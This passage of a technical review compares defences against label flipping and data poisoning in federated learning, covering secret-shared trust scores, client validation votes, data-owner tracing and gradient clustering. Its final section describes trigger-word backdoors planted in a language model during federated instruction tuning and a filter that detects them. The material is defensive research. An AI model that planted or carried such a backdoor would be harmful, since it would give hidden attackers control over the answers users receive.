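|---|---|---|---|
| $x=1$ | (4, 3) | (3, 5) | 27 |
| $x=2$ | (7, 4) | (5, 9) | 71 |
| $x=3$ | (10, 5) | (7, 13) | 135 |

The numbers in the last column lie on a quadratic curve, whose value at zero is $3 \cdot 27 - 3 \cdot 71 + 135 = 3$. This is the inner product of $(1,2)$ and $(1,1)$, which the server can calculate without seeing $(1,2)$. The real protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime, so a single share looks like a random number.

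A round of training has four steps.

1. **Share the updates.** The server trains on its trusted set, announces the length of the reference update and gives each client a share of the update itself. Each client rescales its own update to the same length, rounds the values towards zero and sends encrypted shares to the other clients through the server.
2. **Compute on the shares.** From its shares, each client calculates a share of every update's inner product with the reference, and a share of every update's squared length.
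3. **Check and clip.** The server reconstructs these two numbers for each client. It checks that no update is longer than the reference, divides the inner products by the reference's squared length, replaces negative results with zero and sends the scores to all clients.
4. **Aggregate.** Each client computes the score-weighted average of its shares and sends it to the server, which reconstructs the weighted average of the updates.

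To reduce traffic, Mai and colleagues pack ten parameters into each polynomial. Packing alone would show the server the two products in the example, 1 and 2, instead of their sum, and the server could divide them by its own reference to get the client's update. The clients therefore exchange shares once more in step 2, so that the server can reconstruct only the sum.

The protocol hides each client's updates from the server and from other clients, but the server holds the trusted set of 200 examples in plaintext and learns every client's score. It is less clear what clients learn about the trusted set. In the detailed algorithm, they receive only shares of the reference update, but in the paper's overview they receive the update itself, which would expose the trusted records to gradient inversion.

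Clients also have to trust one another to some extent. With 100 clients in a round, the chosen settings allow for 20 dropping out and 30 pooling their shares, but a larger group pooling shares could reconstruct other clients' updates. A trusted third party has to hand out the keys that clients use to sign their messages.

### Running time, traffic and accuracy

With 100 clients and a network of 1.6 million parameters, a round took each client 3.4 minutes and the server 6.7 minutes. At that rate, the 200 rounds in the accuracy tests would take about 34 hours. With 400 clients, a round took more than an hour. Each client sent and received about 82.5 megabytes per round. Downloading the model and returning an unencrypted update would take about 13 megabytes, at four bytes per parameter. BREA, an older secret-sharing protocol that compares updates with one another and needs no trusted set, required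 1,910 megabytes per client with 300 clients.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, is much slower. Mai and colleagues timed three such schemes on the same network. With 100 clients, the server needed 30 to 37 hours for one round. One of the schemes, PBFL, uses cosine similarity, as FLTrust does. All three also require a client that distrusts a single server to trust two parties not to collude.

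The table gives accuracy in percent when malicious clients flip all their labels, as in the FLTrust tests.

| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, 30% malicious | BREA, no attack | BREA, 30% malicious | RFLPA, no attack | RFLPA, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98 | 82 | 94 | 93 | 96 | 95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88 | 69 | 84 | 81 | 84 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76 | 59 | 70 | 65 | 74 | 69 |

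RFLPA scored 10 to 13 points higher than plain averaging when 30% of clients flipped their labels, and two to four points lower when none did. With 10% malicious clients, the two methods were within a point of each other. The protocol is therefore worth its running time only if the operator expects a large share of attackers, or expects crafted updates, which damage a plain average far more than flipped labels do.

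Mai and colleagues didn't test FLTrust without secret sharing, so their results don't show how much secret sharing lowers accuracy. The loss is probably very small, because rounding is the only change to the calculation and a finer grid reduces the rounding error.

### Hiding the scores as well

Even one score per client can reveal something about the client's data if the server is dishonest. The server could replace its reference with a vector that is zero everywhere except at one parameter, such as the last-layer bias for a rare disease. The inner product would then reveal the sign of that entry in each client's update. In the *Quick, Draw!* study, the sign of a class's bias entry could show that a client had examples of that class. Clients that hold only shares of the reference wouldn't notice the substitution, and the security proof doesn't rule it out, because the proof allows the server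 to know the scores.

Two other protocols hide the scores from the server, which reconstructs only the weighted average. Arithmetic on secret shares uses only additions and multiplications, but FLTrust has to set negative cosine similarities to zero. *LoByITFL* (2024) therefore replaces this step with a polynomial.

A simple polynomial, $(1+x)^2/4$, illustrates the compromise. For the three clients in the earlier FLTrust example, whose cosines were 0.949, 0.707 and −0.949, it gives scores of 0.950, 0.729 and 0.001. But an update at right angles to the reference gets 0.25 instead of zero. Random vectors with millions of entries are almost always nearly at right angles, so an attacker that sent random noise would get about a quarter of the maximum score. A polynomial of higher degree can follow the clipping more closely but takes more computation.

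*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning Without Privacy Compromises* (2024) also computes FLTrust's weighted average on secret-shared updates, but treats the reference update as public. Anyone who sees that update could use gradient inversion to try to reconstruct the records of people in the trusted set. *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) removes the server and assumes that the trusted set itself is public. Every client can then calculate the reference update, and the clients compute the scores together under encryption. Both designs suit trusted sets of non-sensitive data, such as photographs of trucks, better than sets of patient scans.

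### Validation by clients' votes

Clients can also check the model on their own data, so nobody has to hand over a trusted example. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients test the shared model in each round. These clients see only the combined model, so secure aggregation can stay on.

1. The server sends each validator the new model and the last 21 models it accepted.
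2. The validator runs them on its own labelled data. For each class, it measures how often a model misses examples of the class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
3. It calculates how these error rates changed from each model to the next. If the latest change is more unusual than recent ones were, it votes to reject the new model.
4. If at least $q$ validators vote to reject, the server discards the round's updates and returns to the previous model.

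Dishonest validators can vote against good models or for poisoned ones. To withstand both, $q$ must be larger than the number of dishonest validators but no larger than the number of honest ones who notice the poisoning. Honest validators often miss an attack because their own data contain few relevant examples. Andreina and colleagues estimate that if 40% to 50% of honest validators miss an attack, the vote can tolerate three dishonest validators out of ten.

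This estimate leaves no room for false alarms. With three dishonest validators and $q=4$, four of the seven honest validators have to notice a poisoned model to block it, and the three dishonest ones can block a good model if one honest validator mistakenly votes against it. Random selection adds to the risk, because if a fifth of a large population of clients is malicious, about 12% of panels of ten will have four or more malicious members. An attacker that tries in every round will eventually get such a panel.

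In the experiments, one client attacked, and $q$ was five. The attack on CIFAR-10 was a backdoor that made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The validators, using the clients' private data, caught every attempt and rejected 2% to 3% of good models. When the server ran the same check alone, on a trusted set of 1% to 10% of the data, it also caught every attempt but rejected 11% to 19% of good models.

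The attacks on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided among 3,550 clients, flipped the labels of an entire class. The validators caught every attack without a false alarm when they used a history of 20 models, but missed every one when they used a history of 10. All these rates are rough because they come from three attacks in each of five runs.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the method and adjusted its CIFAR-10 backdoor until the model passed the check on the attacker's own data. Validators missed 11% of these attacks when clients held 90% of the data and none in the other two settings. When the server checked alone, it missed a third of them in two of the three settings. Validation data the attacker has never seen has an advantage over a trusted set that leaks, because the attacker can't easily prepare for it.

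Each validator reveals one vote per round and no examples. The main overhead is downloading the older models, about 200 megabytes for each selected client. Andreina and colleagues expect compression to reduce this to 20 megabytes. A rejection also discards the honest clients' work for that round.

The check detects sudden changes, so it may miss clients that flip labels steadily from the beginning, because their effect becomes part of the normal pattern. Nobody checks the validators' own labels, so if annotators at most hospitals make the same mistake, the validators' votes will favour a model that repeats it.

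### Tracing a mistake to a data owner

In another kind of private training, data owners split their whole datasets into secret shares, and a few servers train the model on those shares, so the servers can't inspect a suspicious record or label. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) postpones the check until a user reports that the finished model has misclassified something, then identifies the owners whose data contributed most to the mistake.

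The calculation is similar to the one used for sample weights, but a high score now counts against an example. If training on an example pushed the model towards the wrong answer, its gradient should point in the same direction as the gradient for the reported input labelled with that wrong answer.

1. At several points during training, the servers calculate each example's gradient for the last layers of the network. They compress it in a way that roughly preserves inner products and store it in secret-shared form.
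2. After a report, they compute the cosines between the mistake's gradient and every stored gradient, and add them up for each example, weighted by the learning rate.
3. For each owner, they average the highest scores, 32 of them in the CIFAR-10 tests. An average over all of an owner's examples could hide a few poisoned ones among thousands.
4. They reveal a ranking of the owners, or a list of those above a threshold. Scores for individual examples stay hidden, because they could be used for membership inference.

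The most relevant test for label flips used mislabelled images from one subgroup of CIFAR-10. The test had ten data owners, and the table gives the percentage of malicious owners that each method flagged. The older method, unlearning, approximately removes one owner's data from the model and checks whether the mistake disappears.

| Malicious owners | UTrace | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 92 |
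| 2 | 63 | 55 |
| 3 | 47 | 20 |
| 4 | 24 | 2 |

Unlearning works best against a single attacker. When several owners hold similar poison, removing one owner's data leaves the rest in place, so the model still makes the mistake. UTrace scores each example separately, so it can still flag a poisoned example when other owners hold similar ones. It flagged almost no innocent owners in this test. Even with four attackers, it ranked them near the top, so an investigator who worked down the ranking would find them sooner than the 24% suggests.

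UTrace was much weaker against clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images have correct labels. In one such attack, it identified half of the attackers who acted alone and none of those who acted in groups of four.

Preparing for a trace takes a long time. For CIFAR-10, calculating the gradients took 374 hours on a local network if the servers followed the protocol, and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that didn't. Each trace then took less than a minute in the first case and up to four minutes in the second. Over a simulated long-distance connection, a trace took between two and six hours.

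Rose and colleagues assume that people report mistakes honestly. A dishonest person could submit a misleading report to incriminate an innocent data owner, and the paper mentions cryptographic commitments as a possible protection. Storing gradients allows a trace even after the owners have deleted their data, but it may defeat the purpose of the deletion if someone can reconstruct a record from its gradient.

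Instead of a trusted set before training, UTrace needs one confirmed mistake afterwards. For a diagnostic model, that mistake could mean that a patient received the wrong treatment.

### Public stand-ins and noisy gradients

An operator can avoid exposing clients' records by using public examples or making its own. An image generator could also supply synthetic examples if they looked like the clients' data and matched their labels.

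A stand-in can fail even if all its labels are correct. In the logistic regression example, the trusted point was $(1,1)$ with label 1. If the server instead used a public point at $(2,-1)$, also correctly labelled 1, the reference update would be $(1,-0.5)$. The honest client with the point $(1,2)$ sends the update $(0.5,1)$. The inner product of the two updates is zero, so the server would ignore the client's update.

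In Cao and colleagues' tests, FLTrust worked with a moderately uneven trusted set but failed with a very uneven one. The tests varied only the mix of classes and drew the trusted examples from the same collection as the clients' data, so they don't show how much worse FLTrust would work for a hospital that uses public scans as its trusted set.

Another option is to add random noise to the validation gradient before sending it out. Differential privacy uses such noise to limit how much any single record can affect what others see. Mai and colleagues leave combining differential privacy with trust scores to future work, and warn that limiting what a cosine reveals may make it less useful. They did test adding noise to the clients' own updates, which reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76% to 14% with no attackers.

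Noise on the validation gradient may do less harm, because the filter uses only the gradient's inner products. With 100 trusted records and each record's gradient limited to a length of 1, one record contributes a vector of length at most 0.01 to the average. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to every entry of that average. In a model with 1.6 million parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 12.6, while the average gradient has a length of at most 1, so a picture reconstructed from the noisy average would probably be poor. But the inner product with an update of length 1 typically changes by only about 0.01, because the noise in different entries largely cancels out.

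This calculation leaves out two problems with the method. The validation gradient shrinks as the model improves, so the same noise could overwhelm it late in training. A client that receives a new noisy gradient every round can also combine them to learn more about the same records. FLTrust would need a further change, because it rescales client updates to the length of the reference, and the noise would greatly increase that length.

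### Nobody can check a hidden label

Encryption protects records during the calculation, but the parties still see its result. Wahdany and colleagues' attacks on data curation showed that a finished model can reveal which private records guided the choice of its training data. Secret sharing doesn't prevent this, because the model is the same whether or not the servers saw the records. In *FLVoogd*, Tian (2022) filters updates by clustering them under secure computation, but concedes that an attacker may still be able to reconstruct typical examples of a class.

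Cryptography can prove that a calculation was correct, but not that its inputs were. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) lets clients check that the server has added up their updates correctly. After the server commits to a result, the clients derive a random vector from it and check that their updates' inner products with the vector add up to the result's inner product with it. If two clients send $(0.5,1)$ and $(1,0)$ and the random vector is $(2,3)$, their inner products are 4 and 2. The correct sum, $(1.5,1)$, gives 6, while a falsified sum of $(1.5,2)$ gives 9. The check works even if the server knows the vector, because any change to the result also changes the vector.

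But if a client computed its update on flipped labels, the sum would still pass. Liao and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol and treat malicious updates as a separate problem. RFLPA's consistency checks have the same limit, since they show that a client's shares are consistent with each other but don't show whether its training data was correctly labelled.

Hidden trusted sets are harder to verify than hidden updates. A server could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its trusted set and prove in each round that it used the same examples, but this would not prove that the labels were correct. If the one trusted label in the logistic regression example were flipped, an encrypted filter would still keep only the mislabelled sample, and every proof would be valid. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the trusted set. They suggest dividing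 the set into subsets with different levels of trust, which would still require someone to decide how far to trust each subset.

A hospital that gets a score of zero under RFLPA knows that something is wrong, but not whether its own data or the trusted set is at fault. If the protocol also hides the scores, the hospital may not find out that the server is ignoring its updates. An independent doctor could check whether the trusted set is at fault by inspecting its scans, but that would expose the patients' records to another person.

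## 2020 to 2026: defences that need no trusted set

Encryption can hide a trusted set, but it can't show that the set's labels are right. Some defences avoid this problem by using no trusted examples. They instead have to assume, for example, that most labels are correct, that attackers resemble one another, that training starts without an attack, or that clients report honestly.

### Keeping the samples with a low loss

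Networks usually memorise wrong labels late, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. Small-loss selection therefore trains only on the fraction $1-\eta$ of each batch with the lowest losses, where $\eta$ is the share of labels the defender expects to be wrong. *Co-teaching* (2018) trains two networks side by side, each on the examples with low loss under the other, so that a network is less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

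The defender needs a reasonably accurate estimate of $\eta$. If it assumes 40% when only 20% of the labels are wrong, it discards two correctly labelled examples from a batch of ten, probably unusual ones. The correct label also has to be the most common one among similar examples. This holds for uniform flips, where even random weights did well, but not if an attacker relabels most examples of one class, such as fire engines.

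*FedCorr* (2022) adapts the idea to federated learning, where only the client can see the loss on each of its samples.

1. Each client trains the shared model briefly and calculates a score for how many independent directions its predictions vary in. Wrong labels tend to raise this score.
2. The server fits two bell curves to the clients' scores and treats the group with the higher scores as noisy.
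3. Each noisy client fits two bell curves to the losses of its own samples. The share of samples in the high-loss group is its estimated noise level. The client relabels a high-loss sample if the shared model is confident of another class.
4. Training continues with only the cleaner clients, and the noisy ones use the improved model to correct more labels.
5. All clients then take part in ordinary federated learning.

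During the early rounds, a penalty also keeps each client's model close to the shared one, and this penalty is larger for clients with higher estimated noise levels. Each client keeps its examples to itself, and a hospital with careless annotators can correct its own labels.

A client that lies defeats the method, because the server can't check the score, the losses or the relabelling. An attacker can flip its labels and report a low score, so that it counts as one of the cleaner clients in step 4. Its flipped labels then help train the model that the other clients use to correct their own labels.

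### Comparing the gradients of the flipped classes

The server can look for label flips in clients' updates instead of relying on their reports. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence, later named LFighter, that examines only the part of each update where a flip shows most clearly.

A classifier's last layer has one output per class. The gradient at an output is the predicted probability of that class, minus one if that class is the recorded label. Suppose the model gives a picture of a truck the probabilities 0.7 for "truck", 0.2 for "automobile" and 0.1 for "ship".

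| Output | Gradient, labelled "truck" | Gradient, labelled "automobile" |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Automobile | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Ship | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The flip reverses the sign for the two classes involved and leaves the third unchanged. Jebreel and colleagues measured the effect by training one CIFAR-10 client twice, once with correct labels and once with cats relabelled as dogs. The angle between the two updates was 0.41 degrees for the complete update, 69 degrees for the last layer, and 115 degrees for the parameters of the two flipped classes. FLTrust, which scores complete updates, would have given these two almost the same score.

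LFighter works in four steps.

1. For each class, add up the size of the last-layer gradients over all clients. The two classes with the largest totals are the suspected source and target of the flip.
2. Sort the clients into two clusters by their gradients for these two classes.
3. For each client, find the largest angle between its gradient and any other in its cluster. Average these angles over the cluster and multiply by the cluster's share of the clients.
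4. Drop the cluster with the lower result and average the remaining updates.

If 70 honest clients have an average angle of 60 degrees and 30 attackers have one of 20, multiplying each group's share of the clients by its average angle gives 42 and 6, so the server drops the attackers. The rule favours large, varied clusters because attackers with a common goal usually send similar updates. It can work even when half the clients are malicious, but attackers who varied their updates more might cause the server to drop the honest cluster instead.

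The tests used 100 clients for MNIST and 20 each for CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews, with 0 to 50% of clients malicious. Each malicious client relabelled one class as another, such as dogs as cats. LFighter protected the attacked class throughout. On MNIST, most other defences also worked with up to 40% malicious clients, but on CIFAR-10, whose model had 11 million parameters, most got worse as the share of malicious clients grew. With 40% malicious clients and non-IID data, accuracy on dogs varied during training by 15% of its average under LFighter and 28% under plain averaging, compared with 14% without an attack.

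As published, LFighter's rule for moderately non-IID data drops a cluster in every round, even if no client is malicious. This did little harm in the tests, but the smaller cluster could come from hospitals with unusual patients. If each client holds only one class, LFighter needs a different clustering method and fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class. Jebreel and colleagues suggest finding out which case applies by asking clients which classes they hold or by inferring this from the signs of the last-layer bias gradients. Those signs also exposed clients' labels in the *Quick, Draw!* study. LFighter doesn't need anyone's records for a trusted set, but the server still has to see every client's update.

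### Asking clients how well the model fits their labels

In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), each client reports how accurately the shared model predicts that client's recorded labels, and no updates are inspected. A good model's predictions should differ from flipped labels, so attackers should report low accuracy.

1. The server compares each client's accuracy $a_k$ with the average $\bar a$. It adds $0.1\,(a_k-\bar a)^2$ to the client's trust if the accuracy is above average, and subtracts that amount if it is below.
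2. It replaces negative trust with zero and rescales the values to sum to 1.
3. From the third round, it counts the rounds in which a client's trust is below 0.0005, and permanently excludes the client after six.
4. It averages the remaining clients' models, weighted by trust.

In the tests, 40% of the clients were malicious and swapped all their labels in pairs, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The non-IID data were moderately uneven. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over all training rounds.

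| Defence | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.9 | 54.0 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Median | 96.1 | 95.7 | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| LFighter | 97.5 | 96.8 | 70.0 | 64.6 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1 | 96.8 | 70.1 | 68.2 |

AntiFLipper found every attacker within 18 rounds and excluded no honest client. It clearly outperformed LFighter only on non-IID CIFAR-10, and the attack put LFighter at a disadvantage because LFighter examines two classes, while the attackers flipped labels in all ten. On MNIST, aggregation took the server 3 milliseconds per round, compared with about 120 for LFighter. Checking the accuracy added an estimated 11% to each client's computation.

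Attackers are unusually easy to find when they swap every label. Suppose the shared model is 97% accurate on correct labels. Attackers who flip every label report close to 0% accuracy, the average is about 58%, and each attacker loses about 0.034 of trust in one round, more than three times the 0.01 it started with. If they flip only one class out of ten, they report about 87%, the average is 93%, and each loses only 0.00036. A hospital with unusual patients could easily be six points below average too. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the server may exclude such a client and that partial flips may avoid detection.

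They also assume that clients can't falsify their reports, which would take something like protected hardware to ensure. Without that protection, an attacker can report the average accuracy and lose no trust. The assumption is strong, but the server never examines an update, so the method could in principle protect privacy by running with secure aggregation, provided that clients apply the trust weights themselves.

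### Learning what normal updates look like

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, describe a defence that needs no clean data but does need an initial period without attackers. During these "safe rounds", the server compares the clients' last-layer gradients, sorts the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger, denser one. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores in that cluster. In later rounds it accepts client $k$, with similarity score $s_k$, only if

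$$\frac{|s_k-\mu|}{\sigma} \le z .$$

With $\mu=0.6$, $\sigma=0.1$ and $z=2$, for example, it accepts scores between 0.4 and 0.8.

In GShield's experiments, attackers joined only after 5, 10 or 15 safe rounds. GShield therefore relies on clients known to be honest instead of trusted examples. If attackers take part from the start, their updates can become part of the server's baseline for normal updates. The similarity between honest clients may also change during training, which could make an early baseline unreliable.

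The tests used 50 clients with fairly uneven data, half of them taking part in each round. The table gives the percentage of examples from the attacked class that the model still classified correctly, after five safe rounds. The competing defences are the median; Krum, which uses the one update closest to the others; the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging; and FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and noise.

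| Dataset | Best rival, 5% malicious | GShield, 5% malicious | Best rival, 25% malicious | GShield, 25% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 36.2 | 79.5 | 0.2 | 76.8 |
| Network intrusions | 86.3 | 91.1 | 59.9 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95.6 | 95.9 | 88.8 | 92.3 |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.3 | 97.9 |

GShield's advantage was large on network traffic and small on Fashion-MNIST. Sameera K. M. and colleagues describe a gain of about 23% on Fashion-MNIST with 5% malicious clients, but in their table the gain over the best rival method is less than half a point. The darknet results are also erratic. All four rival methods recognised the attacked class much better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, so something other than the attack must have affected their scores.

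### Comparisons with trusted-set defences

None of LFighter, AntiFLipper and GShield was tested against FLTrust. The available comparisons involve older rules and give mixed results. FLTrust beat the median in Cao and colleagues' own tests, and Mai and colleagues' encrypted version narrowly beat BREA.

The most detailed independent comparison comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*. Their own method, HSCS, also uses a trusted set, but it tests each client's model class by class. If $a_{kc}$ is the accuracy of client $k$'s model on class $c$, and $A_c$ is that of the shared model, the client's score is

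$$\sum_c a_{kc}\,(1-A_c).$$

The server averages only the updates with the highest scores. Classes on which the shared model does badly count most towards the score, because they may be under attack. In an example from the paper, the shared model's accuracies on three classes are 0.24, 0.55 and 0.57. One client's accuracies are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.65, and another's are 0.41, 0.80 and 0.97. Both clients have the same average accuracy, but the first gets a score of 1.19 and the second 1.09, because the second does worse on the shared model's weakest class.

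Five of the 20 clients were malicious. They relabelled one class in the MNIST tests and one or two in the Fashion-MNIST tests. The table gives overall accuracy in percent when 80% or 90% of each client's data came from a few favoured classes.

| Dataset and attack | Share from favoured classes | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | FLTrust | HSCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one class | 80% | 65.5 | 68.7 | 73.5 | 73.7 | 87.2 |
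| MNIST, one class | 90% | 65.0 | 65.7 | 67.2 | 72.5 | 88.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one class | 80% | 67.6 | 62.1 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 76.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one class | 90% | 65.1 | 56.4 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 75.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 80% | 73.4 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 90% | 72.7 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 59.3 | 77.2 |

On MNIST, FLTrust was better than the three rules that use no trusted data, but the trimmed mean beat it in all four Fashion-MNIST tests. In the more uneven MNIST test, FLTrust recognised none of the attacked 5s, and after 100 rounds the attackers still had 10% of the total weight. With IID data, their weight had fallen to zero by round 90.

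These conditions were a poor test of whether trusted examples help against flips. The model was very simple and reached only 84.5% accuracy on MNIST with IID data and no attack. The attackers chose 5s because the model already did worst on them, at about 60%. Krum and the median also scored zero on the 9s, whose labels nobody flipped, so uneven data alone seem to have caused much of the lost accuracy. A run with the same uneven data and no attackers would have separated the effect of the data from that of the flips.

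HSCS was also tested under favourable conditions. Its trusted set was 5% of the training data, or 3,000 MNIST images, while Cao and colleagues had used 100 for FLTrust. HSCS assumes that the server knows the share of malicious clients. A fair test would give FLTrust and LFighter the same clients, the same label flips and the same uneven data, and then vary the size of the trusted set.

### Limiting every client's influence

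Differential privacy offers protection without identifying any attacker. The server shortens each client update to a maximum length $C$, averages the $n$ updates and adds random noise:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} \Delta_k \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right).$$

With $C=1$ and 100 clients, no client can contribute more than 0.01 to the average, whether it holds flipped labels or a patient's rare diagnosis. Strobel and Shokri (2022) therefore argue in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* that robustness to poisoning and privacy go well together. Both require a model that doesn't depend much on small parts of its training data.

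They also point out that the two aims aren't identical, since differential privacy limits the effect of one individual while an attacker may control a group. In its basic form, differential privacy guarantees that one client can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. For $k$ clients acting together, the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is a factor of about 2.7 for one client and 148 for five.

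Clipping also works poorly against flipped labels. It works well against a client that sends an enormous update, but clients with flipped labels train normally. When Jebreel and colleagues tested one client, its complete updates with and without flipped labels were almost exactly the same length. If 20 of 100 clients flip their labels, clipping at an ordinary length leaves their combined influence intact, and the noise affects honest clients as much as attackers.

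The accuracy loss can be severe. In Mai and colleagues' test, noise on client updates cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 14%. That is one setting, and a larger group of clients would need less noise per client, but it shows that a model can be useless even when privacy and robustness are compatible in principle. Strobel and Shokri also cite research in which differential privacy reduced accuracy most for small, disadvantaged groups. Sameera K. M. and colleagues report that GShield still beat its rivals when differential privacy was applied, but they don't give the amount of noise in their description of the test, so the result is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost.

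Noise could also protect the accuracy reports in AntiFLipper. Each MNIST client had about 600 images. By the formula from Rahman and colleagues, 200 reports with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 would need noise with a scale of 33 percentage points per report, enough to hide most differences between clients. If the server collected only 11 reports, which were enough to find every attacker in the MNIST tests, the scale would be about two points, but the server would miss clients that started flipping labels later.

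### Do realistic attacks do much damage?

Many of these experiments make a fifth or more of the clients malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this is unrealistic for systems in commercial use, because an app may have millions of users and an attacker would struggle to control even 1% of their phones. Under such conditions, they found federated learning highly robust even with simple defences that need little computation, such as limiting the length of updates.

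Later results are consistent with this but don't test it directly. Plain averaging worked well with 10% malicious clients in Mai and colleagues' tests and in the *Quick, Draw!* study. It broke down in Rahman and colleagues' tests, where 40% of clients were malicious. None of these studies used an attacker share below 1%.

The argument is also less reassuring for hospitals than for phones. With 20 hospitals, one bad participant makes up 5% of the group, and one specialist clinic may hold most cases of a rare disease. Shejwalkar and colleagues also concentrated on attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. An attacker who relabels one class can seriously reduce accuracy on that class while overall accuracy hardly changes.

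### Poisoned samples in honest organisations

Honest organisations can also collect poisoned data from their users, and counting malicious clients doesn't account for this. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in federated instruction tuning, where organisations jointly train a language model on their own collections of questions and answers. The attacker adds a trigger, such as an odd word, to some questions and gives them all the same harmful answer. In the paper's tests, the model began to learn this backdoor when about 2% of each client's samples were poisoned. Rejecting whole clients can't solve the problem, because every client may hold some poisoned samples.

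ProtegoFed filters the samples once, before training.

1. Each client calculates the gradient of every sample for a small group of trainable parameters near the model's output. It converts each gradient into frequencies, which separate broad patterns from fine detail, and reduces the result to two numbers.
2. It clusters the samples and sends the server the average of the largest cluster, using the full frequency values.
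3. The server clusters these averages and sends back the centre of the largest group.
4. Each client adds this centre to its own data as an extra point, clusters again and keeps only the samples in the same cluster as the centre.

The method needs no checked examples, but it assumes that clean data form the largest group overall, and it would fail if every client's data were mostly poisoned. Its last two steps help clients whose data are mostly poisoned. In one test, 60% of the clients had 70% of their samples poisoned, divided between two attackers with different triggers. Clients working alone found 11% of the poisoned samples, and with the server's help they found 99%.

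In the main tests, with 25 clients and 10% poison on each, ProtegoFed found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned samples and reduced the backdoors' success rate to zero. Filtering lowered accuracy on clean data by less than one point. Clients share only an average gradient, but this gives less protection to a client with very few samples.

Zhao and colleagues tested only backdoors, and their method probably won't work as well on wrong labels. The method relies on many different questions leading to one unusual answer, which gives the poisoned gradients a shared low-frequency pattern. Annotators who make random mistakes give many different wrong answers, so their errors may have no common pattern. If an attacker consistently relabels positive film reviews as negative, the flipped reviews have the same answer as all the correctly labelled negative reviews, so that answer may not distinguish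 them.

One experiment hints that ProtegoFed would miss more errors if they were more varied. When Zhao and colleagues linked the same trigger to four different answers, it found only 62% of the poisoned samples, and many of the samples it removed were clean. Missing those poisoned samples did little harm, because the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. But wrong labels can do harm without a trigger, and those a filter misses can still lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.
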